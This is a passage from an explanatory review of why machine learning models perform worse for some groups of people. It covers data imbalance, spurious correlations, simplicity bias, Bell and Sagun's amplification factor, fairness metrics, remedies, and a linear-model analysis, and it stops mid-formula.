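# Causes of model unfairness beyond data imbalance and spurious correlations

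## The two usual explanations and what they leave out

Machine learning models often make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. In this literature, a group is a set of people who share a recorded attribute, such as sex, annotated race, income band or language, or the data about those people. A performance disparity is a difference between groups in a model's accuracy or error on new data. In a well-known example from 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru audited commercial image recognition systems and measured lower accuracy for darker-skinned women than for any other group.

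Researchers usually explain a model's lower accuracy for one group in one of two ways. Either the training data had too few examples from that group, or the model relied on a feature that correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not in general. To check for these problems, anyone with the data can count the examples from each group and compare the mix of answers between groups. But Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, showed that a training set can pass both checks and still produce a model that is less accurate for one group.

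### How training works

A classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a case, called features, and guesses something unknown about it. A bank might use an applicant's income and debts to guess whether the applicant will repay a loan. To build the rule, engineers collect training examples, each pairing the features of a past case with its label, the recorded answer.

In a neural network the rule is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how wrong each guess is. If the label y is +1 or −1, and s is the network's score, which is higher when the guess leans towards +1, then a common loss is log(1 + e^(−ys)). For a borrower who repaid (y = +1), the loss is about 0.13 when the score is 2 and about 2.13 when it is −2. The training loss L is the average loss over all the examples. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi,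 2022) describes how the parameters θ start at random values and then move step by step against the slope of L.

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version commonly used, estimates ∇L at each step from a small random batch of examples. The formula has no term for groups. A group that supplies 1% of the examples supplies 1% of the terms in the average, so a small drop in loss on the other 99% can outweigh a large rise on that 1%.

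A model with a low training loss can still predict new cases poorly, so engineers hold back some labelled examples as a test set and measure accuracy on those. Vardi gives the example of points that follow a cubic curve plus a little noise. A polynomial of degree 8 fits these points more closely than one of degree 3, but does worse on new points because it has fitted the noise. The degree-8 polynomial has more capacity, meaning it can express a wider range of patterns. Regularisation, a standard way to limit capacity, adds a penalty for complexity to the loss, for instance for large parameter values.

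Most modern networks are overparameterised, with more parameters than training examples. Many parameter settings then fit the training data perfectly, but most of them do badly on new data. Gradient descent still tends to find settings that do well, often without explicit regularisation. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

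*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) distinguishes between hard and soft inductive biases. A hard bias rules out some solutions. For example, an image network can be designed so that it must treat a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears. A soft bias allows every solution but favors some over others. Wilson's example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty Σ γ^j w_j² (γ > 1), which weights the coefficient w_j more heavily the higher its power j. If the data lie on a straight line, countless curves fit them perfectly, and the penalty selects the line.

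Two networks can therefore agree on every training example and still disagree about new people. If they disagree mostly about people in one group, then the inductive bias has affected the gap between groups, and no one could have discovered this by inspecting the training data alone.

### Measuring a gap

In an invented example, a lender tests a model on 200 past borrowers, 100 from each of two groups, and already knows which of them repaid.

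| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 40 | 20 |
| Repaid, model refuses | 10 | 5 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 5 | 25 |
| Defaulted, model refuses | 45 | 50 |

The model is right about 85 of the 100 people in group A and 70 of the 100 in group B, a performance disparity of 15 percentage points. It still satisfies demographic parity, which requires equal approval rates, because it approves 45 people in each group.

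*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) objects that demographic parity permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in another, as long as the same percentage of each is selected. This is roughly what the table describes. The paper also objects that demographic parity can rule out a perfect model. Half of group A repaid and a quarter of group B did, so a model that approved exactly the people who repaid would violate demographic parity.

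They proposed two alternatives that take the true outcome into account. Equal opportunity requires that people with the good outcome have the same chance of approval in every group. The model approves 40 of the 50 such people in group A and 20 of the 25 in group B, which is 80% in both, so it passes. Equalised odds also requires this for people with the bad outcome. The model approves 5 of the 50 defaulters in group A (10%) and 25 of the 75 in group B (33%), so it fails.

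A model is calibrated if its scores match actual outcomes, so that 70% of the people it gives a 70% chance of repaying do repay. *Classification* (2023), a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, defines calibration by group as requiring this match within each group. Of the 90 people the lender's model approved, 60 repaid, so "approved" could reasonably stand for a 67% chance of repaying. That figure is right overall but wrong for both groups, since 89% of the approved applicants in group A repaid and 44% of those in group B did.

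So a single set of counts passes two tests and fails three, and a developer cannot always fix the failures together. A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the outcome. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot satisfy both equalised odds and calibration by group. This result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use to predict reoffending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry recounts the dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate for white defendants. However, Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

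Calling a measured disparity unfair takes a further judgement, and philosophers disagree about what that judgement requires. Hedden holds that calibration within groups is necessary for fairness. Hellman treats a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as only a sign of possible unfairness, because base rates also affect that ratio. Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve that accuracy without making predictions unreasonably worse for others. On their view, the cause of a gap helps decide whether the model is unfair, because the cause determines what improvement is possible.

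However, these measures cannot identify the cause of unfairness. Hardt and his co-authors proved that situations with different underlying structures can produce identical statistics of outcome, prediction and group. A lender who has only the table above cannot know whether the training data included too little from group B, the group's outcomes are harder to predict, or something else went wrong.

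### Under-representation

The first usual explanation is under-representation, or data imbalance, meaning that a group supplied too few training examples. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei et al., 2025), which examined 415 papers, describes imbalance as the commonly accepted cause of uneven performance. It also gives a minimal example in which one group supplied 99% of the training data and the other 1%, and the correct boundary between the two labels differed between the groups. The trained classifier learned the majority's boundary. On a test set with equal numbers from both groups, it scored 100% for the majority and 65.33% for the minority. It predicted the positive label equally often for each group, so demographic parity held exactly.

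The example works only if the groups need different rules. If one rule worked for both, data from the majority would help the minority just as much.

Developers usually correct data imbalance by collecting more data from the smaller group, repeating its examples during training, or giving each of them more weight in the loss. In practice, they quickly run out of new data to collect. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) calls imbalance a major source of bias and warns that data become scarce when a developer tries to balance several protected groups, diseases and hospitals at once.

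Balancing the training data does not always close the gap, either. In their review, Li and his co-authors cite face recognition research in which racial gaps persisted after balancing. They also trained a small network to predict high income from US census records, with equal numbers of women and men and of high and low earners, and its accuracy was still 85.15% for women and 78.38% for men. They conclude that such results challenge the accepted account, and conjecture that some groups are inherently harder to classify.

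The evidence from other fields is more mixed. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021) found that error rates stayed higher for people of colour than for white users when each group supplied the same amount of data. Models trained on balanced data did narrow the differences, but they performed worse overall.

### Spurious correlation

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. Li and colleagues constructed an extreme one from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task was to recognise blond hair, and they kept 89,754 pictures in which hair colour and sex matched perfectly, so sex alone was enough to predict the label. A rule about hair and a rule about sex fit such data equally well, and only the inductive bias determines which one a network learns. A network that learns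 the rule about sex will fail on everyone who breaks the pattern. As the researchers put exceptions back into the training set, accuracy rose on a test set with equal numbers of each combination of sex and hair colour.

The usual remedy is to sample the training data so that every combination of feature and label appears equally often, which breaks the link between them. *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) reports that doing this for pictures in which the background went with the label improved accuracy for the group on which the model had done worst. Other methods try to remove the misleading feature from the model's internal calculations.

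Removing a spurious feature can increase a model's error. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020), Khani and Liang showed that when there are more features than training examples, the same training set can be paired with one test set on which keeping the spurious feature gives lower error and another on which removing it does. Whether removal helps a group therefore depends on that group's test data, even if the training set is balanced.

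Spurious correlations could also explain the gaps between groups that remain when the data is balanced. Balancing by group and label can leave the label correlated with features that nobody annotated, such as hairstyle, camera or background. Wang and colleagues, whom Bell and Sagun discuss, attribute the remaining bias to these hidden correlations. This explanation is hard to refute by inspecting a dataset, because some other feature could always be responsible. Refuting it requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time.

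### What counts as a cause

Such experiments treat something as a cause of a gap if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the gap. Under-representation is a cause in this sense in the census data. When Li's team cut the number of examples from one sex and left the other alone, accuracy fell for the sex they had cut and stayed level for the other. The gap that remained when both sexes had equal numbers of examples must have another cause, and the two causes can operate together.

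Most causes are interactions between the data and the model. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on eleven mixtures of two groups, ranging from 0% to 100% of one group, with the same total number of examples each time. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included them. On photographs of skin lesions, accuracy for images from one source dropped by almost 10% when the mixture contained none of them.

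The effect tracked how far apart the two groups lay in the model's representation, the internal numbers into which it converts each input. A group's scarcity in the earlier training, the model's earlier accuracy on that group and the group's mix of labels did not consistently account for the difference. The team also proved a limited version of the claim. If only the last layer of the network changes, and the two groups' representations nearly coincide within each label, altering the mixture can hardly change either group's accuracy.

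*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports the same condition in an experiment on wrong labels. Using medical images, researchers relabelled a random 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on the corrupted data and ten on the original, and tested them all on correct labels. The mislabelled group lost accuracy when the groups were easy to tell apart. When the images only weakly indicated a person's group, the corruption did no statistically significant harm, because the models learned the right rule from the other group and applied it to both.

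Wrong labels can therefore cause a gap with one combination of model and data but not with another. When factors interact like this, it is often impossible to say how much of the gap each one caused, which is one reason researchers still dispute whether bias is fundamentally a data problem.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on algorithmic bias traces problems to many stages of a system's life, from the framing of the problem through training to deployment. Neither counting the groups nor comparing their labels will reliably expose the following candidates:

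- a preference for simple patterns, where one group's examples are simpler than another's
- the use of one shared model for groups that need different rules
- prediction rules that their designers keep simple on purpose
- features that are noisier for one group, or leave out more of what matters
- a proxy label, a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome of real interest and misstates it for one group
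- training choices, such as when to stop, and chance, such as the random starting values
- compression of a finished model, and training methods that protect privacy
- design decisions in language models, such as how the software splits text into units

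## How a model favours the group it finds easier

When a simple rule works for one group and another group needs a complicated one, a network large enough to learn both can still end up more accurate for the first group, because networks tend to learn simple patterns first and then rely on them. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. At first they studied it mostly for its benefits, since it helps explain why overparameterised networks predict new cases so well.

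### Simple patterns first

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, compared networks during training with a linear classifier, a rule that adds up weighted features and checks whether the total passes a threshold. In one task, a network sorted small photographs into two sets of five categories each. They measured how much of its success the linear classifier could account for:

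μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

Here Y is the right answer, F is the network's guess and L is the linear classifier's guess. I(F;Y) is how much F reduces uncertainty about Y, and I(F;Y|L) is how much F reduces it once L is known. When the network had caught up with the linear classifier, μ was 80% of I(F;Y). A random classifier with equally informative guesses would have accounted for only 31%. The network later learned more complicated distinctions while keeping the simple ones.

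A model's preference for simple features can also do harm. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, give the example of telling white swans from bears. Colour is easy to learn and works for most pictures but fails on polar bears, while shape is harder to learn but works for nearly all pictures. To study how models choose between simple and complex features, they built datasets in which they could measure a feature's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary it needs.

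They also made pictures by placing a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. After training, they shuffled one half among the pictures so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the digits lowered the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles made almost no difference. On some of their synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when more complicated ones predicted the label better.

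There is no settled definition of "simple" outside such constructed data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic pictures because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. They provide a definition, but only for very shallow networks. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns rather than simple ones, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in natural data. If so, a model could find a group easy because its pictures resemble one another, even if the pattern they share is complicated.

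The strength of the bias also depends on the network's design. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) traces the bias mainly to the activation function, the small formula that each unit applies to its inputs. The bias appears in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, as well as in older image networks. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, found that their transformers learned how small sets of words interact before they learned interactions among larger sets.

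### From features to groups

In Shah's pictures, every example contained both the simple feature and the complicated one. Bell and Sagun asked what happens when one group of people has the simple feature and another has the complicated one. They hypothesised that a network trained on both groups would favour the easy group and fit the hard group worse as a result, even with equal numbers from each group and no link between group and label.

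Testing this requires a baseline, because a hard group would have lower accuracy anyway. They obtained one by training a separate model on each group. Call the groups α and β, let M_α and M_β be the separate models, and let M be a model trained on both groups together. The estimated difficulty disparity is the gap between the separate models, each tested on new examples from its own group:

d̃ = acc(α, M_α) − acc(β, M_β)

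The observed difficulty disparity is the gap within the joint model:

d = acc(α, M) − acc(β, M)

The amplification factor is k = d / d̃. Above 1, joint training has widened the gap, and below 1 it has narrowed it. In an invented example:

| | Group α | Group β | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 92% | 84% | 8 points |
| Joint model | 91% | 79% | 12 points |

Here k = 12/8 = 1.5. If the joint model had scored 90% and 86%, k would have been 0.5.

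A value of k is hard to interpret without the accuracies used to calculate it. A k above 1 does not prove that either group lost accuracy. A joint model that scored 98% and 86% would also have a k of 1.5, although both groups would be better off than with separate models. The ratio also becomes unstable when the separate models perform almost equally well. If the estimated gap is 0.5 points and the observed gap is 1 point, k is 2. If chance variation in the test set had reduced the estimated gap to 0.1 points, k would have been 10.

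### What makes a group difficult

An auditor would like to identify the hard group from the data before anyone trains a model. Bell and Sagun tested whether this was possible using the broad classes, such as flowers and insects, in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. They trained ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, on ten random splits of the collection and measured how well it distinguished each pair of classes. It separated flowers from aquatic mammals almost perfectly, but did much worse at separating insects from other invertebrates.

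They repeated the test with nine other models, including much smaller networks and some that used features pretrained on huge image collections. Pairs that were hard for one model tended to be hard for the others, so part of the difficulty lies in the data. This tendency was weak for some models, so part of the difficulty also depends on the model.

Next they took the average picture of each class and checked whether the distance between two averages predicted how hard that pair was for the models. It hardly did, with an R² of 0.058, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For many pairs, accuracy fell as the distance grew. This is good evidence that this simple statistic is a poor predictor of difficulty, but averaging discards most of what is in a picture, and a richer description of the data might do better.

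### A task made from an easy pair and a hard pair

Bell and Sagun controlled difficulty directly by joining two of these pairs into a single task. The easy group contained aquatic mammals and flowers, and the hard group contained medium-sized mammals and carnivores. One label covered both kinds of mammal, and the other covered flowers and carnivores. Both groups had the same number of pictures and the same mix of labels.

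ResNet-18 learned the easy group faster but eventually reached perfect training accuracy on both, so it had enough capacity for both groups. A developer who looked only at training accuracy would have seen no gap at the end. On new pictures, however, accuracy stayed much lower on the hard group. This gap peaked after a few training steps, fell slightly and then levelled off above the gap between separately trained models. Most of the excess came from lower accuracy on the hard group.

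The joint network had twice as much data as either separate network, yet its average accuracy was lower, so a shortage of examples does not explain the result. In similar experiments with pictures of clothing and with handwritten letters, the final gap was also wider than predicted from separate training. For the letters, it was only slightly wider, and partway through training it was narrower than predicted.

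Joining the pairs makes new mistakes possible. The joint network can confuse a carnivore with an aquatic mammal, which has a different label. A network trained on only one pair never has to tell the two apart. Some of the extra errors could come from this added task rather than from a preference for the easy group.

Bell and Sagun dealt with this when they estimated k. They built 30 such tasks with different difficulty gaps and fitted a linear regression of the observed gap on the estimated gap, with extra terms for how easily the network could separate the classes across the two groups. In these experiments, k is the slope on the estimated gap. Estimating k this way also avoids dividing by a gap close to zero.

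For ResNet-18, k was 1.19 ± 0.12. For LeNet, a much smaller image network from the 1990s, it was 0.84 ± 0.04, which means that joint training narrowed the gap. If these margins are standard errors, as in the paper's charts, the ResNet-18 value is only about 1.6 standard errors above 1, which on its own is weak evidence of amplification. The evidence that LeNet narrows gaps and that the two networks differ is much stronger.

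LeNet's result is not a reason to prefer small networks, because the models that did not amplify gaps were also inaccurate overall. Bell and Sagun suggest that these models may have been too weak to learn the task for either group. Across all the models tested, k rose with average accuracy. A team that picks the most accurate model would therefore tend to pick one with a high k, though its gap in percentage points could still be smaller than a weaker model's.

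### Which training choices changed k

Using ResNet-18 and the same 30 tasks, Bell and Sagun then varied one setting at a time.

| Change | Effect on k |
|---|---|
| More units in each layer (greater width) | fell almost to 1 |
| Stopping training early | higher, with a peak of about 1.2 |
| Stronger weight decay | almost none |
| Gradient penalty | fell below 1 at every setting tried |

The result for early stopping fits the hypothesis well. Networks learn simple patterns first, so a network whose training stops early has had less time to learn the more complex patterns needed for the hard group. Developers often stop training early to prevent overfitting, which could widen the gap between the groups.

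Bell and Sagun expected stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, to push the network towards simpler solutions and so raise k. They were surprised that it had no effect, and suggest that the result may depend on the model and dataset.

The gradient penalty limits how sharply the network's output changes when its input changes. It replaces the loss L with

L′ = L + λ(‖∇ₓf(x)‖ − C)²

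where ∇ₓf(x) is the slope of the output with respect to the input, λ sets the strength of the penalty and C is the target steepness. A low C favours smooth, simple functions and a high C favours more complicated ones. If simplicity bias were the whole explanation, a low C should have raised k. Instead k fell below 1 for every value they tried. The penalty may be useful, but this result does not show that it works by counteracting a preference for simplicity.

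### Faces and homes

The stitched tasks use groups of animals and plants. To study groups of people, Bell and Sagun used FairFace, a collection of 97,698 photographs of faces. Three crowd workers voted on the apparent age and race of the person in each photograph. Bell and Sagun gave each annotated race the same number of photographs and the same distribution of ages, then trained ResNet-18 from random starting values to place each face in one of nine age bands.

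The joint model did worse on black-annotated faces than on most other groups, and in all but one comparison the gap was wider than predicted from separate training. In comparisons with white-annotated faces, every gap was smaller than predicted. A single model trained on a balanced dataset can therefore widen the gaps around one group and narrow those around another. Saying that ResNet-18 amplifies disparities would be misleading without naming the groups.

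Bell and Sagun criticise the makers of FairFace for labelling race as if it were something objective that an observer can read from a face. The makers also did not report whether they had trained the annotators. The results concern how strangers classified people from a photograph, which may differ from how those people describe themselves.

The other case study used Dollar Street, a collection of 23,724 photographs of objects and people in homes around the world that also records each household's income. The task was to assign each photograph to one of 138 categories, and the groups were income quartiles. Every gap between the poorest quartile and a richer one was wider after joint training, including the richest quartile's lead over it. The gaps between the richest quartile and the two middle quartiles shrank slightly.

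This is weaker evidence than the FairFace result, because Bell and Sagun equalised the number of pictures per quartile but had too few pictures to match the mix of objects across quartiles. A model trained only on the poorest homes can learn which objects are common there, whereas a joint model learns the average mix across all incomes. That difference alone could lower the joint model's accuracy for a quartile whose homes contain unusual objects.

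The features also came from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which under-represents many regions and social groups. Bell and Sagun accept that this could explain why pictures from poor households are harder to classify. But they argue that it cannot explain amplification, presumably because the separate and joint models used the same pretrained features.

The income gap has persisted in newer models. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) tested CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption matches a picture, on Dollar Street and found that its scores generally rose with household income. In *STAMP* (2026), better architectures raised accuracy for all income groups, but more for high-income homes. Neither paper compared joint with separate training, so these results confirm the gap but don't show whether joint training amplifies it.

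### Correlations that nobody recorded

Hidden correlations may instead explain these gaps. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise objects or activities in photographs of people. They then trained a second network to guess each person's gender from the first network's outputs. If those outputs revealed more about gender than the true labels did after random errors had made them equally accurate, the first network had amplified the link between gender and the label.

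Balancing the data hardly changed this. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the second network's accuracy exceeded the expected level by 9.9 percentage points before balancing and 10.4 afterwards. On imSitu, a collection of activities, the excess was 20.5 points before and 21.6 after.

Wang's team illustrated how this could happen. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but unlabelled children often appear in the cooking scenes. A network may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men in the rest of the dataset, the network will then wrongly label more women than men as cooking.

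*DPA* (2024) demonstrates the mechanism with a planted cue. It uses 288 COCO images for each combination of gender and presence or absence of a sink, with single pixels altered so that an unlabelled signal links gender to the answer. The trained model learned this link and amplified it, even though the recorded attributes were perfectly balanced.

A similar objection applies to FairFace, where Bell and Sagun could match the groups only on attributes the annotators had recorded. Suppose poor picture quality was correlated with old age in one group but not in another. A model trained only on the second group would not learn that cue, but a model trained on both groups might learn it and apply it to everyone. The second group would then lose accuracy only under joint training, which is the pattern Bell and Sagun attribute to simplicity bias.

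The explanations can also overlap, since the network may rely on the cue because it is simple. The stitched tasks do not rule out this overlap either, because aquatic mammals may be easy to recognise due to the water in the background.

However, amplification does not require hidden correlations. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) predicts it in a simplified mathematical model with balanced groups and no spurious correlation. Wang's evidence also concerns how much outputs reveal about gender rather than a gap in accuracy. Both mechanisms are plausible in FairFace, but the published experiments cannot show how much each contributed.

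Unrecorded differences can be large. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a search for previously undefined subgroups among patients screened by a model for an enlarged heart. The model detected 10% of the cases in one subgroup and 98% in another, and the gaps between subgroups were larger than those between groups in the patients' records. A search through many possible subgroups will produce some large gaps by chance, but the detection rate differed significantly in 7 of the 15 subgroups.

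### Newer, pretrained models

Bell and Sagun trained most of their networks from scratch, whereas developers now usually fine-tune a large pretrained model. Such models may show more amplification, since k rose with accuracy and pretrained features gave high accuracy. But no published study appears to have measured k on a pretrained transformer.

Jimenez-del-Toro, Ozbulak and colleagues (2026) came closest in *The Interplay of Demographic Composition and Supervision Budgets*. They fine-tuned pretrained vision models to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays and diabetic eye disease on photographs of the retina. They trained some models only on patients under 60, some only on patients aged 60 or over, and some on a mixture. All the models had the same total number of training examples, whereas Bell and Sagun's joint models had more data than their separate ones.

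On the X-rays, training on a mixture of younger and older patients worsened performance when sick patients were scarce. The team scored models by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones. With 100 sick patients in the training data, the model trained only on younger patients scored 0.058 higher than the mixed model, and the one trained only on older patients scored 0.105 higher. With 300, the mixed model scored higher than the younger-only model. With 500, neither single-age model had a significant advantage over the mixed model.

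On the retinal photographs, neither single-age model had a significant advantage over the mixed model at any dataset size, and the mixed model beat the older-only one with 300 sick patients. These scores cover test patients of all ages, so they show whether mixing helped overall but not which age group gained or lost. The confidence intervals also leave out variation between training runs. The results suggest that the disadvantage of a shared model can disappear with more data, but they are not a replication of Bell and Sagun's work.

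An apparent confirmation from microscopy no longer holds. Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann (2026), in *Are Vision Foundation Models Foundational for Electron Microscopy Image Segmentation?*, first reported that joint training on several sets of microscope images made pretrained models much worse at outlining structures. After they found and corrected an error in their code, joint training generally matched or improved on separate training.

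Direct comparisons between architectures point in different directions:

- *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) covers systems that check whether a camera sees a real face or a fake. A small transformer trained from scratch had an error rate of 1.35% for African subjects and 0.41% for East Asian subjects. A pretrained transformer narrowed this to 0.66% and 0.53%, but it was also a different model, so pretraining may not deserve all the credit.
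- *Faces of Fairness* (2025) found the largest gender-related bias in transformers and large multimodal models when the task was to recognise facial expressions. A ResNet was more even across groups.

Early stopping may also have a different effect in language models. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested which gender the Pythia language models assumed for people in various occupations at different points in training. Stopping the 6.9-billion-parameter model early lowered its accuracy on a language benchmark by 1.7% and improved the paper's fairness measure by 92.5%. The larger model also made more assumptions about gender than a much smaller one.

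This is the opposite of what Bell and Sagun found for early stopping and width, but the two teams measured different harms. A model can learn more stereotypes as it trains while its accuracy for a hard group is still catching up. A developer who stops early to reduce stereotyping would therefore need to check the accuracy gap separately.

### Giving the harder group more data

Bell and Sagun tried two remedies on FairFace. First, they restored the black-annotated pictures they had set aside to balance the groups, which gave that group about 1.6 times as many pictures as any other. This substantially narrowed the accuracy gap between that group and each of the others. Second, they returned to the balanced data and made each black-annotated picture twice as likely to appear in a training batch. This oversampling also helped, but less.

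They advise measuring a trained model's accuracy on each group to decide which one needs more data, even if that makes the dataset deliberately unequal. The remedy's success does not confirm their explanation, because more examples could also help if hidden correlations or a lack of data had caused the gap.

Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with pretrained networks in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles*. They trained on mixtures ranging from all women to all men and called a group harder if it had lower accuracy at an equal split. In recognising blond hair in CelebA photographs, men were the harder group, even with equal numbers of each combination of sex and hair colour. The best mixture, 80% men, narrowed the gap between the sexes by 3.4 percentage points compared with an equal split and slightly raised overall accuracy. For lung disease on chest X-rays, where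 the two sexes were almost equally hard, the best mixture was 60% women.

Giving a group more data does not always help it. In the fine-tuning experiments by Alloula and colleagues, some groups with the lowest initial accuracy gained almost nothing from a larger share of the data. The team also tested two models, each pretrained on more than a million medical images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing it by imaging procedure or camera view raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. These experiments changed each group's share of a fixed total, whereas Bell and Sagun added new examples. The results still suggest that a small trial is worthwhile before paying to collect more data from a group.

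Matching the number of hard cases may not help either. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) trained networks to outline breast tumours on MRI scans, with equal numbers of patients from three age bands. The score for overlap with an expert's outline was 0.040 lower for the youngest patients than for the oldest. When each age band had 143 easy and 206 hard cases, the difference was still 0.036. Tumours in the youngest patients were 66% larger on average and varied more in size, so a hard case in one age band may have little in common with a hard case in another.

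Claucich's team averaged the predictions of up to 20 networks that differed only in their random starting values and the randomness of training. On CelebA, this raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men, the harder group, and by 0.7 points for women. Shah and colleagues had found that such ensembles did not remove simplicity bias in their constructed datasets, so the gain on CelebA may come from cancelling out chance errors. That would help the harder group more if its predictions vary more from one network to the next.

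## Why one shared model can widen a gap: the mathematics

Bell and Sagun measured amplification in neural networks trained on photographs. Those networks are too complicated to solve on paper. Linear models, which add up weighted features, are much easier to analyse, and they can also widen a gap between groups of equal size. An example with a single feature shows why.

### One line for two groups

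Suppose a model predicts a number y from one feature x. In group 1 the true rule is y = w₁x, and in group 2 it is y = w₂x, with w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. Each group makes up half the data, x averages zero in both groups, and there is no noise. The variance of x, its average squared distance from the mean, is 2 in group 1 and 1 in group 2.

Separate models recover both rules exactly, so neither group has any error. A joint model that sees only x must use one weight w for everyone. For a person in group 1, the squared error is (w − w₁)²x². Since x² averages 2 in that group, its average error is 2(w − w₁)². In group 2 the average error is (w − w₂)². Least squares, the standard method, chooses the w that minimises the average over everyone:

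½ · 2(w − w₁)² + ½ · (w − w₂)²

The minimum is at w = (2w₁ + w₂)/3, which is 5/3. This misses group 1's weight by 1/3 and group 2's by 2/3, so the errors are:

- group 1: 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9
- group 2: 1 × (2/3)² = 4/9

The group with less variance has twice the error. Group 1 has more large values of x, which produce large squared errors, so the fitted line ends up closer to group 1's rule. Any two weights that differ by 1 would give the same errors.

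The amplification factor k is undefined here because the estimated gap is zero. Joint training created the entire observed gap of 2/9.

Suppose the groups supply shares p₁ and p₂ of the data and have variances v₁ and v₂. Their errors are equal when p₁√v₁ = p₂√v₂, which in this example does not happen at equal group sizes. Group 2 would have to supply about 59% of the data, and both errors would then be 0.34. That would lower group 2's error but raise group 1's from 0.22. A model with a separate weight for each group would remove both errors, but it would need each person's group as an input.

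The fitted weight also varies by chance from one sample to the next. If a sample gave w = 1.75 instead of 1.67, group 1's error would fall from 0.22 to 0.13 and group 2's would rise from 0.44 to 0.56. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that, for shared linear predictors of this kind, chance error in the fit can help at most one group. The other group loses more than the first gains, after weighting each group by its importance in the objective. More data from either group can help both, because they share the predictor. But the same error in the predictor can still harm one group more than the other, because the groups' features have different distributions.

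### Many features and larger models

Subramonian, Bell, Sagun and Dohmatob developed a much more general version in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*. Each person has d features that follow a normal distribution, and the label is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise. The spread of the features, the true weights and the amount of noise can differ between groups.

Their model uses ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large parameter values. To vary the model's size, they first mix the d features at random into m new ones and then fit one parameter to each:

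minimise (1/n) Σ (prediction − y)² + λ‖η‖²

Here n is the number of training examples, η is the list of m parameters, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model is a simplified neural network with one hidden layer of m units, which have no activation function. Training adjusts only the parameters that combine the units' outputs.

Let R₁ and R₂ be the two groups' errors, f₁ and f₂ the separate models and f the joint model. The theory uses three quantities:

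| Quantity | Definition | Bell and Sagun's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected difficulty disparity (EDD) | \|R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)\| | estimated difficulty disparity, d̃ |
| Observed difficulty disparity (ODD) | \|R₂(f) − R₁(f)\| | observed difficulty disparity, d |
| Amplification of difficulty disparity (ADD) | ODD / EDD | amplification factor, k |

The match is not exact. R is the average squared distance from the noise-free label, so it leaves out irreducible error, which even the best possible predictor would make. The absolute values also hide the direction of a gap. If group 1 is worse off by 1 unit under separate training and group 2 is worse off by 2 units under joint training, ADD is 2 even though the gap has reversed.

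The main theorem gives each group's error when n, d and m are all large and in fixed proportion to one another. It splits the error into two parts:

R ≈ B + V

V is the error that label noise adds, and B is the error that would remain without it. (Statisticians call B the bias, which has nothing to do with unfairness.) In a joint model, noise from both groups contributes to each group's V, and any difference between the groups' true rules contributes to B. For ordinary ridge regression with a negligible penalty and far more examples than features, the formulas give 2/9 and 4/9 for the one-feature example.

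Subramonian and colleagues illustrate the theory with similar settings. The two groups have equal size and equal noise but different true rules, and one has twice the feature variance of the other. With ordinary ridge regression, ADD was above 1 at every ratio of features to examples they plotted. It was highest when there were very few features per example and when the number of features equalled the number of examples.

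The high values with few features need careful reading. A separate least-squares model has error

σ²φ / (1 − φ)

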